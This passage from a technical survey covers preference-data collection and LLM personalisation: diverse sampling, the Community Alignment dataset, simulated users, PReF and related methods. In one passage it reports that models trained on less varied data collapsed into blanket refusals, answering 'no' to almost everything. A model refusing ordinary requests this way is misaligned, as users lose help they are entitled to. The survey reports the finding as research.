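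The researchers also measured what appears in candidate sets, which bears more directly on data collection. They drew four independent responses from a model, the most that collectors usually show, and checked whether at least one expressed a given value. They report that in 60% to 80% of cases the four included no traditional or survival-oriented response. Their averages across models suggest somewhat higher figures, with no traditional response in 85% of sets and no survival-oriented response in 70%.

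### Asking for four different responses at once

Raising the temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model picks each word, makes the wording more random but doesn't produce different values. The researchers tried several temperatures up to 1, and responses at higher temperatures did not consistently cover more of the two dimensions. At a temperature of 1, GPT-4o's four answers to "I'm procrastinating, can we chat?" all began with "Of course!" and asked what was on the user's mind or what they were putting off.

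Using many models doesn't solve the problem either if they all tend to give the same kind of response. The researchers instead propose negatively correlated sampling, in which including one kind of response in a set makes another of that kind less likely.

Suppose a model writes religious replies a quarter of the time. If it samples four replies independently for each set, 68% of sets will include at least one religious reply, because some sets will contain two or three and others none. If it instead writes exactly one religious reply for every set, the overall share is still a quarter, but every rater can choose a religious reply.

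The researchers' method needs only one model and a change to its instructions:

1. The collector gives the model the user's prompt and asks it to "Generate four responses that represent diverse values", with a marker at the start of each.
2. The model writes all four in a single output. Each new response follows the earlier ones in the same text, so the model can take them into account and avoid repeating them.
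3. A program splits the output at the markers.
4. The rater sees the four responses as separate options and picks one.

Given the procrastination prompt and these instructions, GPT-4o wrote four replies: one treating a break as healthy, one proposing to talk through the task, one suggesting just five minutes of work, and one saying that life isn't all about productivity. A rater's choice among them could show whether they want company or encouragement to start working.

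The share of sets with at least one traditional response rose from 15% to 60%, and the share with a survival-oriented one from 30% to 53%, even though the instructions mention neither value. If every response had the same chance of expressing a given value, matching this coverage with independent samples would take about 23 responses per prompt for traditional values, more than most raters would read carefully, and about 9 for survival values.

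The instructions may also make traditional responses more common overall, so coverage alone doesn't prove that the responses are negatively correlated. Independent sampling would reach 60% coverage if one response in five were traditional. Better coverage helps a collector whatever the cause, but about 40% of sets still had no traditional response and 47% had no survival-oriented one.

It is also unclear how well the method works for other kinds of taste. The two dimensions came from existing research, and the researchers checked them in a smaller exploratory study with about 200 people in each of the five countries. Participants could describe a better answer if none shown suited them, and wrote their own preferred answers to four further prompts. The two dimensions stood out in what people wrote, but other differences may have gone unnoticed. The researchers present their negative result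 as the stronger one, because if ordinary sampling misses even two of the broadest known differences in values, it probably misses narrower ones. They concede that they have less evidence of their own method capturing preferences beyond these two dimensions. Asking a model for diverse values, for instance, won't necessarily make its responses vary in length or warmth.

### What models learned from each kind of set

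The researchers then tested whether better candidate sets lead to better training. They took the opening prompts from PRISM, which they chose because its raters were diverse and many of its conversations concerned values, and used 5,463 for training and 608 for testing. They built three versions of the dataset with different responses:

- four independent responses from Llama 3.3 70B;
- PRISM's original responses, which came from an older group of 21 models;
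- four negatively correlated responses from Llama 3.3 70B.

In every version, a GPT-4o judge replaced the human rater and always picked the response that best expressed one target value. The researchers repeated the experiment for each of the four values.

The researchers tried four ways of teaching a model the judge's preference. The simplest, prompt steering, puts ten examples of earlier prompts and chosen responses in the model's instructions. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to imitate the chosen responses, and direct preference optimization also uses the rejected ones. Group relative policy optimization is a form of reinforcement learning in which the model writes several responses to a prompt and learns from how each scores relative to the others. The researchers applied all four methods to Llama models with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, then asked the judge whether the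 adapted or the original model better expressed the target value. A 50% win rate for the adapted model means that adaptation made no difference.

These are the win rates for the larger model after Direct Preference Optimization:

| Target value | One model, independent responses | PRISM's 21 models | One model, negatively correlated responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secular-rational | 51% | 52% | 64% |
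| Traditional | 50% | 53% | 82% |
| Self-expression | 59% | 62% | 87% |
| Survival | 58% | 60% | 85% |

One model with the new instructions clearly beat 21 models without them. The method also helped with secular-rational and self-expression values, which the models already favour, because a model can learn a value from a comparison only when the chosen and rejected responses differ on it. If all four responses are equally secular, the judge has to choose based on tiny differences or at random, and a model trained on those choices learns little about secular values.

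Across all combinations of value, method and model size, independent sampling gave win rates between 40% and 68%. Negatively correlated sampling did better than both alternatives in 31 of the 32 combinations. The exception was prompt steering towards survival values with the smaller model, where the win rate was 43%, compared with 49% for PRISM's responses. The researchers describe the win rates of the three training methods on their new sets as around 70% to 90%. This holds for most combinations, but five of the six results for secular-rational values were below 70%.

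In reinforcement learning, the model writes new responses during training, so it might find a traditional one that the dataset lacks. Even so, win rates after training on independent samples stayed between 43% and 65%. The judge has few chances to reward a traditional response if the model rarely writes one.

The settings differed between runs, however. With the less varied datasets, models trained towards survival or traditional values tended to collapse into refusals, and some answered "no" to almost everything. To prevent this, the researchers often used a stronger penalty for moving away from the starting model, which also limits how much a model can learn. But negatively correlated sampling did best even where the penalty was the same. For self-expression values with the larger model, it reached 64%, compared with 43% for independent samples and 50% for PRISM's responses.

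Using a language model as the judge weakens these results less than it might seem. On 120 comparisons, the judge matched the researchers' own labels 86% of the time for traditional and secular-rational values and 78% of the time for survival and self-expression. Because the same judge chose the training responses and scored the results, its errors don't affect the main finding that models failed to learn its preferences from one kind of candidate set but learned them from another. The greater difference from real data collection is that the judge evaluated every prompt by a single value. A person choosing a recipe or a cover letter has other things in mind, so their choices are weaker evidence about any one value. A high win rate also shows only that a model expresses more of the target value, not that anyone would prefer its answers.

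### What the released dataset contains

The researchers used the new sampling method to collect Community Alignment, a public dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in the same five countries. They gathered it in two rounds in 2025 through a data-labelling company, which paid $28 to $90 an hour depending on country and education. About two-thirds of the comparisons are in French, Italian, Portuguese or Hindi.

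In each comparison, people choose among four responses written by Llama 3.3 70B. In the first turn of a conversation, three are negatively correlated and the fourth is the default response, which the model is told only to keep short but complete. In later turns, all four are negatively correlated. For the negatively correlated responses, the model is also told to leave out phrases such as "From Y perspective", so that a response isn't labelled with the value it represents.

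Raters began with prompts supplied by the researchers and then wrote their own. Of the 90,256 conversations, 62,295 start with a supplied prompt. For 2,582 of these prompts, at least ten people judged the same responses. Methods for sharing labels between raters need this overlap, which PRISM lacks.

The dataset also contains more data per person than PRISM. The median rater completed 26 conversations and made 67 comparisons, whereas the researchers count 6 conversations and 19 comparisons for the median PRISM participant. A personalisation method can therefore learn from some of a person's choices and be tested on many others.

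Raters also explained their choice in 44% of comparisons. One praised a response for its measured advice and for recognising that children develop at their own pace. These explanations are particularly useful when the candidate responses are varied, because responses that differ in values usually also differ in tone, detail and accuracy, and the choice alone doesn't show which difference mattered.

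For quality control, staff also read samples of the written reasons, looking for signs of carelessness or AI-written text. The training tasks included tests in which only one of the four responses was related to the prompt. The researchers removed more than 350 people who repeatedly failed the checks.

These checks affected who could take part. Raters had to read instructions and give their reasons in English, even if they judged responses in Hindi or Portuguese, so the data may not represent people who speak no English. Many raters over 55 struggled with the software and needed help by video call. The researchers ran the second round to recruit more people from groups that the first had missed. They also marked a subset of 2,215 raters whose age, gender and ethnicity roughly match their country's, but they couldn't balance it by education, so it still isn't a representative sample.

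The supplied prompts also omit some subjects on which people's values probably differ a lot. Llama wrote the prompts from lists of everyday uses, and the researchers told it to avoid politics, physical and mental health, and human rights, among other topics. Raters could still raise these subjects in their own prompts, since the instructions invited them to discuss something important to them, including religion and politics.

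### Choosing from a set that no user would see

Responses chosen to be diverse may not resemble the ones users normally see. Someone who asks a chatbot for help with procrastination normally gets one default answer, or several that are nearly identical. Community Alignment mostly records choices between responses that were generated to be different. A reward model trained on it may learn to tell a religious reply from a secular one but still be poor at ranking two secular replies that differ slightly in tone. Developers who want a reward model to make these finer distinctions have a reason to collect preferences on their chatbot's usual answers, though those answers vary less and so reveal less about differences in values.

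The default response in each opening turn partly addresses this, because it shows how often people prefer an ordinary answer to the varied ones. In the YouGov survey, Americans preferred the ordinary answer more than half the time. Later turns have no default response, so we can't tell from the data whether a rater would have preferred the model's usual answer to all four responses.

Variety also matters after training if a developer personalises by drafting several responses and showing the user the one a reward model scores highest for them. Suppose the reward model has learned that a grieving user wants a religious reply. If the assistant drafts four responses independently and only 15% of such sets contain a religious one, the user will get a secular reply at least 85% of the time. The developer can ask for diverse drafts at this stage too, or train the assistant to write religious replies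 for this user more often.

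## Simulated people in place of real ones: PersonalLLM and FSPO

Even in Community Alignment, each rater made far too few comparisons to train a separate reward model for that person. Researchers developing personalisation methods therefore often use simulated users, programs that answer preference questions in place of people.

A simulated user can answer any number of questions, and the researcher can look up its true preferences. Nobody can look up a real person's, so it is hard to measure how far a method falls short of the best possible accuracy. Suppose a model correctly predicts 70% of someone's choices. If that person's scores for the two responses always differ by 1 point, then under the Bradley-Terry model even a perfect predictor would be right only 73% of the time, so 70% is close to the maximum. If the person always picks the response they score higher, 70% is a poor result.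 Researchers can't distinguish these two cases using a dataset in which each person answers each question only once.

A personalised model also writes new responses that nobody has rated, so the same person has to check them after every change to the method. Zollo, Siah and colleagues (2024), in *PersonalLLM*, call human evaluation the gold standard but consider it impractical or even impossible to use throughout a method's development.

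### PersonalLLM: users built from reward models

Zollo and colleagues built their simulated users from ten existing reward models. They expected these models to agree that a good answer beats a bad one, but to disagree about which good answer is best. They therefore collected 10,402 open-ended prompts and had eight leading models of the time, including GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus, answer each one. All ten reward models then scored every answer.

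A simulated user's score for a response is a weighted sum, with the reward models' scores in place of features such as warmth:

score = w₁ × RM₁ + w₂ × RM₂ + … + w₁₀ × RM₁₀

The weights are positive, add up to 1 and differ from user to user. Simulating a new user takes almost no extra computation, because the reward models have already scored all the answers and the program only has to draw new weights.

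The program draws the weights from a Dirichlet distribution, a standard way of dividing a total into random shares, with a setting, α, that controls how even the shares are. A large α gives every user nearly equal weights, so they all want nearly the same thing, while a very small α makes each user practically a copy of one reward model. Zollo and colleagues set α to 0.05 for most of their work. A user's largest weight then averages more than 70% of the total, so a population of 1,000 consists mostly of ten basic tastes with some blending.

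These users still disagree a good deal. A majority of the 1,000 users preferred the same answer, out of eight, on only about half of the prompts. On roughly 60% of prompts, at least five of the eight answers were some user's favourite. The users also disagreed more on prompts containing words like "imagine" or "poem" than on prompts beginning with "who" or "when", as one would expect of real people.

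For comparison, the researchers tried persona prompting, in which a model judges answers on behalf of a described person. They gave 500 descriptions to one of the reward models. One answer won a majority on nearly 90% of prompts, and at least five answers had a supporter on only about 30%. The comparison of how many answers had a supporter somewhat favours PersonalLLM, since its 1,000 users have more chances than 500 to include an unusual taste. A reward model may also be worse than a chat model at acting on a description, so the result doesn't show that persona prompting always produces such uniform users.

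Disagreement alone doesn't make the users realistic. To compare them with people, Zollo and colleagues gave them multiple-choice questions from OpinionQA, a dataset of American survey answers. The score is 1 when the simulated population spreads its answers exactly as the real one did. PersonalLLM's users scored 0.839, higher than any language model in the original OpinionQA study, though often by only one or two hundredths over the best of those models. But because the score compares populations, simulated users can match an even split on each of two questions while pairing the answers in ways that no real person would. Personalisation depends on those pairings because it uses some of a person's answers to predict others.

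Zollo and colleagues don't claim that their simulated users closely resemble real people. They compare PersonalLLM to ImageNet, a collection of labelled pictures on which methods had to tell apart 120 breeds of dog. Few people need a program to do this, but methods that did better on ImageNet also did better on useful tasks.

Because its users are simulated, PersonalLLM could run experiments that would be very expensive with people. In one, it created 10,000 past users with 50 rated prompts each, then tried to personalise answers for 1,000 new users who had rated only five randomly chosen prompts. For each new user, the program found the 20 most similar past users and showed a small Llama model three answers those users had liked. The model's own answers were then graded with the new user's scoring rule. Examples from similar users worked only slightly better than examples from the new user's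 own five prompts.

### FSPO: training a model to adapt from a few examples

In *FSPO*, Singh, Hsu and colleagues (2026) train a model on simulated users and then use it with real people. Their main dataset has 1,500 personas, each a short description of someone of a given age, gender and part of the world. A language model decides which of two responses each persona would prefer. The questions are everyday requests for advice, such as what to do at the weekend. The researchers also built one dataset of film and book reviews in different styles and another of explanations for readers with different levels of education. Together the datasets hold about 1.4 million comparisons.

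FSPO stands for few-shot preference optimization, and "few-shot" means that the model learns from a handful of examples in its prompt. Training repeats these steps:

1. The program picks a simulated user.
2. It draws a few of that user's comparisons, usually four or eight, and puts them in the model's prompt.
3. It draws another comparison by the same user and adds only its question to the prompt.
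4. It calculates how likely the model is to write the response the user chose and the one they rejected.
5. It adjusts the model to make the chosen response more likely relative to the rejected one.

The version that worked best uses a variant of Direct Preference Optimization called IPO. Let h measure how far training has moved the model towards the chosen response:

h = log(new probability of chosen / old probability of chosen) − log(new probability of rejected / old probability of rejected)

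The penalty is (h − 1/(2β))². If β = 0.1, the target for h is 5, at which the ratio of the chosen response's probability to the rejected one's is about 148 times what it was before. Exceeding the target also increases the penalty, so training doesn't keep widening the gap.

Different users often choose opposite responses to the same question. A model that ignored the examples would be trained towards both responses, so it reduces the penalty by working out from the examples what each user wants. The program also draws a new set of examples each time it returns to a user, so the model cannot rely on a fixed set. After training, the model needs only a few comparisons from a new user and no further adjustment.

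One set of eight comparisons, each with two possible outcomes, can distinguish at most 2⁸, or 256, kinds of user. In an optional extra step, the model first writes a description of the user from the comparisons and then answers using that description. For the persona of a 53-year-old travel blogger, it described someone who valued human connection, nature and personal growth, which fits parts of the persona but omits the blog.

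### Making the personas varied and consistent

Singh and colleagues argue that synthetic data transfers to people only if it is both varied and consistent. To vary the responses, they had a model list several viewpoints on a question and then write one response from each. For a question about learning to cook, these might be watching videos, buying a recipe book and taking a class. They also used several families of models. They measured how similar in meaning ten responses to the same prompt were. Raising the temperature from 0.3 to 1 lowered the average similarity only from 0.96 to 0.94. Writing from different viewpoints lowered it to 0.78, and also using several models lowered it to 0.71.

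The researchers had the model label every pair twice, with the order reversed the second time, and discarded pairs on which its choice changed. They also found that short personas left many preferences unspecified. A persona that doesn't mention food, for example, gives no reason to prefer either of two restaurants, so the labels in such cases were close to random. To fix this, a model chose one response at random and added a sentence to the persona to justify the choice. The researchers then relabelled all of that persona's comparisons using the longer description.

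This reduced the average uncertainty of a label from 0.64 to 0.13 nats, where a fair coin toss has an uncertainty of 0.69 nats. That is roughly like going from picking the same response 66% of the time to picking it 97% of the time.

One advantage of the random choices is that a persona's tastes need not follow the language model's stereotypes about, say, young women in Asia. But random choices may also break up real patterns, since people's tastes in food, travel and work are probably related. Real people may also have some of the contradictions that the researchers removed. The researchers treat it as a fault in the labels when a persona prefers a vegan cake recipe in one comparison and a steakhouse in another, but plenty of people would happily choose both.

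### Two win rates that measure different things

Singh and colleagues report that FSPO wins 87% of comparisons with simulated users, averaged over the three kinds of task, and 70% with real people. For the simulated users, GPT-4o read each persona and judged whether that user would prefer FSPO's response or one from the original model, Llama 3.2 3B, which was given no information about the user.

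For the second figure, the researchers recruited 50 people through Prolific. Each person first chose between two responses nine times, and FSPO used these choices as its examples. They then compared FSPO's responses with a baseline's on 11 new everyday questions. The 70% combines results against two baselines: the original model and a version trained to imitate varied responses from the dataset.

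The two figures are therefore not comparable. The closest match is on the everyday questions with the original model as the opponent, where FSPO won 82.6% of the time with simulated users and 68.2% with people:

| Who judged | Model tested | Opponent | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o as personas | Trained on pooled preferences | Original model | 72.4% |
| GPT-4o as personas | FSPO | Original model | 82.6% |
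| GPT-4o as personas | FSPO, writing a description first | Original model | 90.3% |
| GPT-4o as personas | Original model, given the true persona | Original model | 90.9% |
| 50 people | FSPO | Original model | 68.2% |
| 50 people | FSPO | Model imitating the dataset | 72.3% |

This 14-point gap doesn't measure how much the win rate falls when real people replace simulated ones, because the two studies were run differently. The simulated win rate excludes cases where GPT-4o's choice changed when the order of the responses was reversed. Those are probably the closest calls, and people had to choose every time. For the human study, the researchers also matched the competing responses in length, formatting and number of viewpoints.

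The 68% result with people is unlikely to be chance, since it would be about two and a half standard errors above 50% even if each person's answers counted as a single observation. It is less clear that personalisation caused it. On the simulated users, a model trained on everyone's pooled preferences, with no information about the individual, already won 72.4% of the time, and FSPO's personal examples added about 10 points. The human study had no such baseline, so people may have preferred FSPO partly because its answers were better for everyone. Giving each participant some answers based on another person's choices would have separated the two explanations.

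PRISM provides better evidence that the method can personalise for real people. After training on PRISM's data, FSPO predicted held-out choices correctly 82.8% of the time, compared with 61.7% for training on pooled preferences. Because this training used real people's preferences, the test doesn't show whether synthetic personas are a good substitute. Singh and colleagues also give few details of how they divided the data.

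### How much disagreement the researcher builds in

A method's apparent benefit depends heavily on how much the users in a dataset disagree, and in a simulation the designer decides how much they do. In *When Personalization Meets Reality*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested eight methods on three datasets. The first, P-SOUPS, is a synthetic dataset whose personas have opposite preferences about expertise, informativeness and style. The second uses eight reward models from PersonalLLM as its users. The third, TL;DR, contains real judgements of summaries of Reddit posts, taken from the five raters who had judged the most.

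| Dataset | Pairs with any disagreement | Pairs where at least 30% differ from the majority | How often the majority's choice matches a given user's |
|---|---|---|---|
| P-SOUPS | 100% | 98% | 51–59% |
| PersonalLLM | 87% | 16% | 33–93% |
| TL;DR | 49% | 27% | 81–87% |

The last column shows how accurate a model could be if it learned the majority's taste perfectly and ignored the individual. In TL;DR, this model would be right at least 81% of the time for every rater, so personalisation could add at most 19 points, and less if the raters sometimes contradict themselves. In P-SOUPS, personalisation could add more than 40 points.

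The measured gains followed this pattern. Dong and colleagues found differences of up to 36% between methods where users strongly disagreed, but nearly all methods performed about equally well on TL;DR. Testing only on P-SOUPS might therefore suggest that personalisation is essential, while testing only on TL;DR might suggest that it is barely worthwhile. Neither dataset measures how much people disagree about a chatbot's answers in general, because the five prolific raters of summaries in TL;DR are hardly typical users and the disagreement in P-SOUPS was built in by design.

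PersonalLLM's average also hides one user who agreed with the majority only 33% of the time. For this user, a reward model trained on pooled data failed, while training a separate model for each user worked well. The method that did best on average, a single model trained on everyone's choices together with each user's identity, only partly succeeded.

Dong and colleagues also tested whether personalisation weakens a reward model's other abilities. They started with a model that was already good at recognising safe and well-reasoned answers, trained a copy on each user's preferences, and tested the copies on RewardBench, a standard set of comparisons for reward models. Performance on safety and reasoning fell by up to 20%. The losses were large for copies trained on P-SOUPS and PersonalLLM and small for those trained on TL;DR.

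This test measures how reward models rank responses, so it doesn't show that a chatbot would become 20% less safe. But the scores would be less reliable for training a chatbot or choosing among its drafts. The cause is uncertain. Training on users with unusual tastes may have shifted the model away from safe answers, or any further training may have erased what it had learned earlier. The small losses on TL;DR suggest that further training alone isn't enough to cause the damage, but the datasets differ in much more than the level of disagreement in them.

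### Stable by construction

The main objection to simulated users is that they know their own minds too well. A PersonalLLM user applies the same ten weights to every prompt and always picks the higher score. Dong and colleagues point out that such data is perfectly consistent by construction, while people are probably consistent less than 90% of the time, a rough figure that they base on standards for psychological surveys. (Repeated ratings by the same people show how inconsistent they can be.)

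Consistency makes each answer more informative. Suppose users are of two types that prefer opposite responses, and a method has to identify a new user's type. If users always choose according to their type, one comparison is enough. If they do so 73% of the time, a method that goes with the majority of their answers needs 11 comparisons to be right 95% of the time. A method that needs ten answers from a simulated user may therefore need many more from a person.

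Researchers can fix part of this by adding noise, for example by having the simulated user choose with Bradley-Terry probabilities. But the underlying scores stay fixed, so the noise only adds random errors around one set of weights. It doesn't represent someone who wants blunt answers at work and warm ones at home, or whose taste changes over a month. PersonalLLM's simulated users, like Barreto and colleagues', also suit methods that assume taste is a weighted sum.

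Users played by a language model have no fixed formula, and they are less stable than the objection implies. In August 2026, Ford, Bahk and colleagues tested six models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*. They gave each model a description of someone's preferences and asked about flights, apartments and hotels. They asked for the most the person would pay for an item, and for how much the price of one offer would have to change to make the person indifferent between it and another.

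The model's answers about a person should be consistent with each other. Suppose it answers that the person would pay up to $400 for a flight listed at $360, and up to $300 for one listed at $220. The first flight is then worth $40 more to the person than its fare, and the second $80 more. If the model is asked how much the second fare could rise before the person had no preference between the two flights, its answer should be $40.

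Ford and colleagues put each question to each model 15 times and averaged the answers, so that random variation would mostly cancel out. For all six models, they ruled out the possibility that a single set of dollar values explained all the averages. Even the best-fitting values were off by 2% to 6% of the typical price for flights and apartments and by 19% to 45% for hotels. Depending on the model, answers to the two kinds of question differed significantly in 42% to 88% of comparisons and clearly favoured opposite offers in 2% to 13%.

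Ford and colleagues collected no human answers, so the models' inconsistency isn't evidence that simulated users behave like people. The models may contradict themselves where people don't. The study also concerns prices, so it doesn't show how consistently a model playing a persona would choose between two chatbot responses. But it reveals a kind of error that FSPO's checks would miss. Those checks repeat the same kind of question, with the order reversed or at a different random draw, whereas the clearest failures in the audit appeared between two different kinds of question. A labeller could therefore pass FSPO's checks without having a single set of preferences.

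FSPO also used GPT-4o to complete the personas and to judge the results. If GPT-4o is wrong about what a 70-year-old in South America would like, that mistake can enter the training data and then count as success in the test.

### What a simulated result is worth

Researchers learn more from a method's failure in simulation than from its success. If a method can't learn the preferences of a simulated user who has ten fixed weights and never makes a mistake, it is unlikely to do better with real people. Simulation also helps answer questions about the method itself, such as whether accuracy improves with more raters, because the researcher can change one thing and hold everything else constant.

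Some evidence suggests that comparisons between methods on simulated users also hold for real people. *Inference-Time Personalized Alignment with a Few User Preference Queries* (2025) first tested its method on simulated users, some perfectly consistent, some following Bradley-Terry probabilities and some played by GPT. It then tested the method on 960 people from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for paid online tasks, half of whom acted out a short persona. The method did better than the alternatives in both tests, although the human test covered only two domains.

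A simulation can't establish how large an advantage would be with real users, because the size depends on how much users disagree and how reliably they answer, and the researcher sets both. For the same reason, collectors can't use a simulation to determine how many comparisons to ask of a new user. They could make better guesses by first asking a small group of real people the same questions twice, then adjusting the simulated users to disagree with each other and change their answers about as often as that group did. They would still need real people to find out whether anyone likes the personalised answers.

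Singh and colleagues suggest using synthetic data mainly where real data is missing, for instance when a company launches a personalised feature and has no record of what its users like. The company could train on simulated users first and add real comparisons as they arrive. A poor simulation would then do limited harm if the company tests the model on its real users and puts their choices ahead of the personas'.

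## Learning a new person's taste from ten comparisons: PReF

A company that collects comparisons from its users must decide what to ask each new user first. Shenfeld and colleagues developed PReF (Personalization via Reward Factorization), which estimates a person's taste from 10 to 20 comparisons and uses the answers so far to choose the next comparison. Users only pick between two responses, so they don't have to state their criteria.

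Like Barreto and colleagues' model, PReF scores a response by a weighted sum of shared features, which Shenfeld and colleagues call base functions. Weights can be negative, so one person can dislike what another likes. With six to eight base functions, learning someone's taste means estimating that many weights.

### Learning the base functions

The training data forms a large table with a row for each person and a column for each pair of responses. A cell contains 1 if the person chose the first response, contains 0 if they chose the second, and is empty if they never saw the pair. The program has to learn both the people's weights and the base functions from this table. A neural network computes the base functions from the text, so they also apply to responses that nobody has rated.

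Learning the weights and features at the same time is unstable because a prediction depends only on their product. Doubling every feature and halving every weight leaves every prediction unchanged. Training can also stall, because a person whose weights start near zero has almost no influence on the features. Shenfeld and colleagues found that networks trained from random starting points varied widely in quality.

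Training therefore begins with singular value decomposition, a standard way to factorise a table that finds a few numbers for each row and column whose products come as close as possible to the cells. The row numbers become the starting weights, and the network learns to reproduce the column numbers. This start is crude because it treats a single choice as a probability of 0 or 1, but it captures the main patterns of disagreement.

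The program then uses maximum likelihood to adjust the weights and the network together, making the recorded choices as probable as possible under the Bradley-Terry model. A penalty on the squared weights stops them from becoming extreme. When Shenfeld and colleagues removed either the factorised start or the penalty, results varied more across ten training runs.

### Choosing the next question

For a new user, PReF only has to estimate the weights. The penalty again pulls them towards zero, so before the first answer PReF treats the user as having no preference between any two responses, even if one is good and the other is bad.

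The program then looks for the pair of responses on which its prediction could be furthest from the truth. Let d be the list of differences between two responses on the base functions, β the strength of the penalty, and p the predicted probability that the person picks the first response. The program sums the information from past questions in a matrix:

H = βI + the sum over past questions of p(1 − p) × ddᵀ

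Here I is the identity matrix, and ddᵀ is the matrix of products of each pair of entries in d. The inverse of H is the uncertainty matrix, which describes how uncertain the weights remain after the answers so far. The uncertainty about a new pair is √(dᵀH⁻¹d), and PReF selects the pair with the largest value for the person to compare next.

Suppose there are two base functions, warmth and brevity, with a penalty of 1 and both weights estimated at zero. At the start, the uncertainty matrix is diag(1, 1), meaning that it has those numbers on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The first question compares two responses that differ by 1 on warmth and are equally brief. With weights of zero, the predicted probability is 50%, so p(1 − p) = 0.25. H becomes diag(1.25, 1) and the uncertainty matrix becomes diag(0.8, 1). A second pair that differed by 1 on warmth alone would have an uncertainty of √0.8,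 or 0.89, while a pair that differed by 1 on brevity alone would still have an uncertainty of 1. The next question should therefore be about brevity. (Updating the estimated weight after the first answer changes the 0.8 to 0.81, which doesn't affect the decision.)

A pair can be a close call without being uncertain in this sense. If someone has given dozens of mixed answers about warmth, PReF will predict 50% for the next pair that differs in warmth, but that prediction will have little uncertainty, so the next question will be about something else.

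The theory behind the rule gives only a weak guarantee of accuracy, because its error bound includes a factor that grows exponentially with the number of base functions. This factor is the same for every pair, so it does not affect which question the rule chooses next. In tests on simulated users, 15 questions chosen by the rule gave the same accuracy as more than 40 random ones.

### Tests on simulated users

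Shenfeld and colleagues found few datasets in which many people had judged the same pairs, so they used GPT-4o to simulate the raters. Their first dataset, Attributes, covers seven qualities, such as length, formality and humour, each with two opposite traits. Each simulated user prefers two traits, for instance concise and formal responses, which gives 84 users. Each user judged the same 100 pairs.

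The second dataset uses PRISM's prompts and participant profiles but not the participants' own ratings, because different participants almost never rated the same responses. For each of 2,262 controversial prompts, a model rewrote an existing response to suit a randomly chosen participant. GPT-4o then chose between the two versions on behalf of 50 participants, based on their profiles. This produced about 110,000 choices, or 3% of all possible pairings of a participant with a prompt.

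Shenfeld and colleagues compared PReF with a single reward model for everyone and with a separate one for each user. They measured how well each model ranked unseen pairs for new users, on a scale where guessing scores 50% and a perfect model 100%. With fewer than ten answers from a user, PReF scored 10% to 15% higher than the shared model. Its responses also beat the original language model's more often, by around 10% on the PRISM-based data and more than 25% on Attributes. A separate model needed over 500 comparisons from one user to perform at its best, and they estimate that PReF needs 25 times less data to match it.

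Comparing PReF with two other personalisation methods is a harder test. On Attributes, VPL, which infers a hidden description of a user from their choices, scored 78% after five answers, and PReF scored 77%. After 20 answers, PReF scored 85% and VPL scored 80%. PAL, which scores a response by its distance from the user's ideal, reached 61%.

PRISM's participants had also written instructions for their ideal model, so the researchers could compare personalising from choices with personalising from stated wishes. Responses that followed the written instructions beat unpersonalised ones 61.9% of the time, while PReF's responses beat them 76.7% of the time after five comparisons and 80.2% after ten. However, a model playing the participant judged the responses in this test.

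These results are for users who suit the method. On Attributes, every user has two fixed tastes, and the base functions were learned from other users whose tastes were drawn from the same list. GPT-4's labels for the learned functions matched several of the original qualities, including formality and length.

### The human study

Shenfeld and colleagues also recruited 28 volunteers, though their breakdown of results covers only 25. The volunteers were graduate students and postdoctoral researchers at Harvard and MIT, mostly in science and engineering. Each saw 30 prompts, each with two responses, and could pick one response or neither. PReF chose the first 15 prompts and used the answers to estimate the person's weights. The other 15 were selected at random to test those estimates, and the volunteers did not know about the switch.

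Each test question paired GPT-4o's default response with a revision of it. The researchers had generated many revisions with randomly chosen attributes, and PReF picked the one that scored highest for the volunteer. Volunteers preferred the personalised revision 67% of the time, with a 95% confidence interval of 57.4% to 76.6%.

The result is encouraging because the base functions came entirely from simulated users and still helped with real ones. But like FSPO's human study, this one doesn't isolate the effect of personalisation. Perhaps most of these volunteers would have preferred, say, a more concise version, in which case one revision could have served them all. Some volunteers chose the personalised response almost every time, while others were close to indifferent.

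### Do personal weights help on real data?

The Community Alignment dataset has the overlap between raters that Shenfeld and colleagues lacked. *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* used this dataset and PRISM's real ratings to test a similar method, which separates shared preferences from personal ones. The researchers could therefore remove the personal part of each user's weights and check whether predictions got worse.

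Removing the personal part of the model changed accuracy by less than a tenth of a percentage point for 200 English-speaking users from Community Alignment, who had a median of 225 comparisons each. The personal part didn't improve accuracy even for users with at least 250 comparisons. For 60 new users, fitting personal weights to five comparisons lowered accuracy by 1.2 points, and fitting them to as many as 50 comparisons never did better than using the population's weights.

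The researchers added artificial tastes to check that their method could detect personal ones. On simulated users with opposing tastes, a user's own weights predicted 91% of choices, compared with 52% for one set of weights shared by everyone. Adding an artificial preference to PRISM's data raised accuracy from 54% to 83%. The method can therefore find strong tastes in the expected form, but the real data may contain weaker ones or ones that the features don't capture.

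This is evidence against the general approach more than against PReF itself, which the study didn't test. PReF trains its network to find features on which people disagree, whereas the study used fixed features from an existing reward model. The study did test *LoRe* (2025), a closely related method that also combines shared reward functions with personal weights. LoRe predicted 99.5% of the training choices but only 61% of new ones, while the reward model it started from predicted 64%. LoRe's originally published accuracies were higher, apparently because of an error in preparing the data.

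Personal weights may also matter little if the system has already personalised the responses in another way. *Rethinking Personalized Generation* (2026) tested this with PReF and several similar methods, each picking from 64 drafts that a model had written with the user's profile in its prompt. In its tests, swapping in another user's fitted parameters changed the overlap between the chosen draft and a reference text by at most 0.0008 on a scale of 0 to 1. A collector should run this swap before paying for more comparisons, since it needs no new labels.

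### Learning while serving the user

PReF collects a user's comparisons before it personalises any responses, which suits a short quiz at sign-up. A system can instead learn during ordinary use by showing two answers to each request and asking the user which is better. But a pair that tells the system a lot about the user's taste may be less helpful to the user. For example, the most informative pair for learning whether someone prefers brevity is a very short response and a very long one, and the user may have no use for one of them.

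Researchers treat this as a dueling bandit problem. In a bandit problem, a program repeatedly chooses among options and learns only about those it tries. In the dueling version, it tries two at a time and learns which one is preferred. *Inference-Time Personalized Alignment with a Few User Preference Queries* applies bandit methods to finding one user's favourite response to a single prompt, but judges them only by the quality of the final pick and the number of questions asked. In an online system, the responses shown before the final pick also matter.

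Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *T-POP*, use one of the two answers mainly to serve the user and the other mainly to learn. Their method leaves the language model unchanged and trains a small network to score text for each user. In every round it goes through these steps:

1. The program writes the first answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It adds the language model's probability for each possible token to the small network's score and picks the token with the highest total.
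2. It writes the second answer in the same way but gives a bonus to tokens about which the network is uncertain.
3. The user picks an answer, and the network retrains on all of that user's choices so far.

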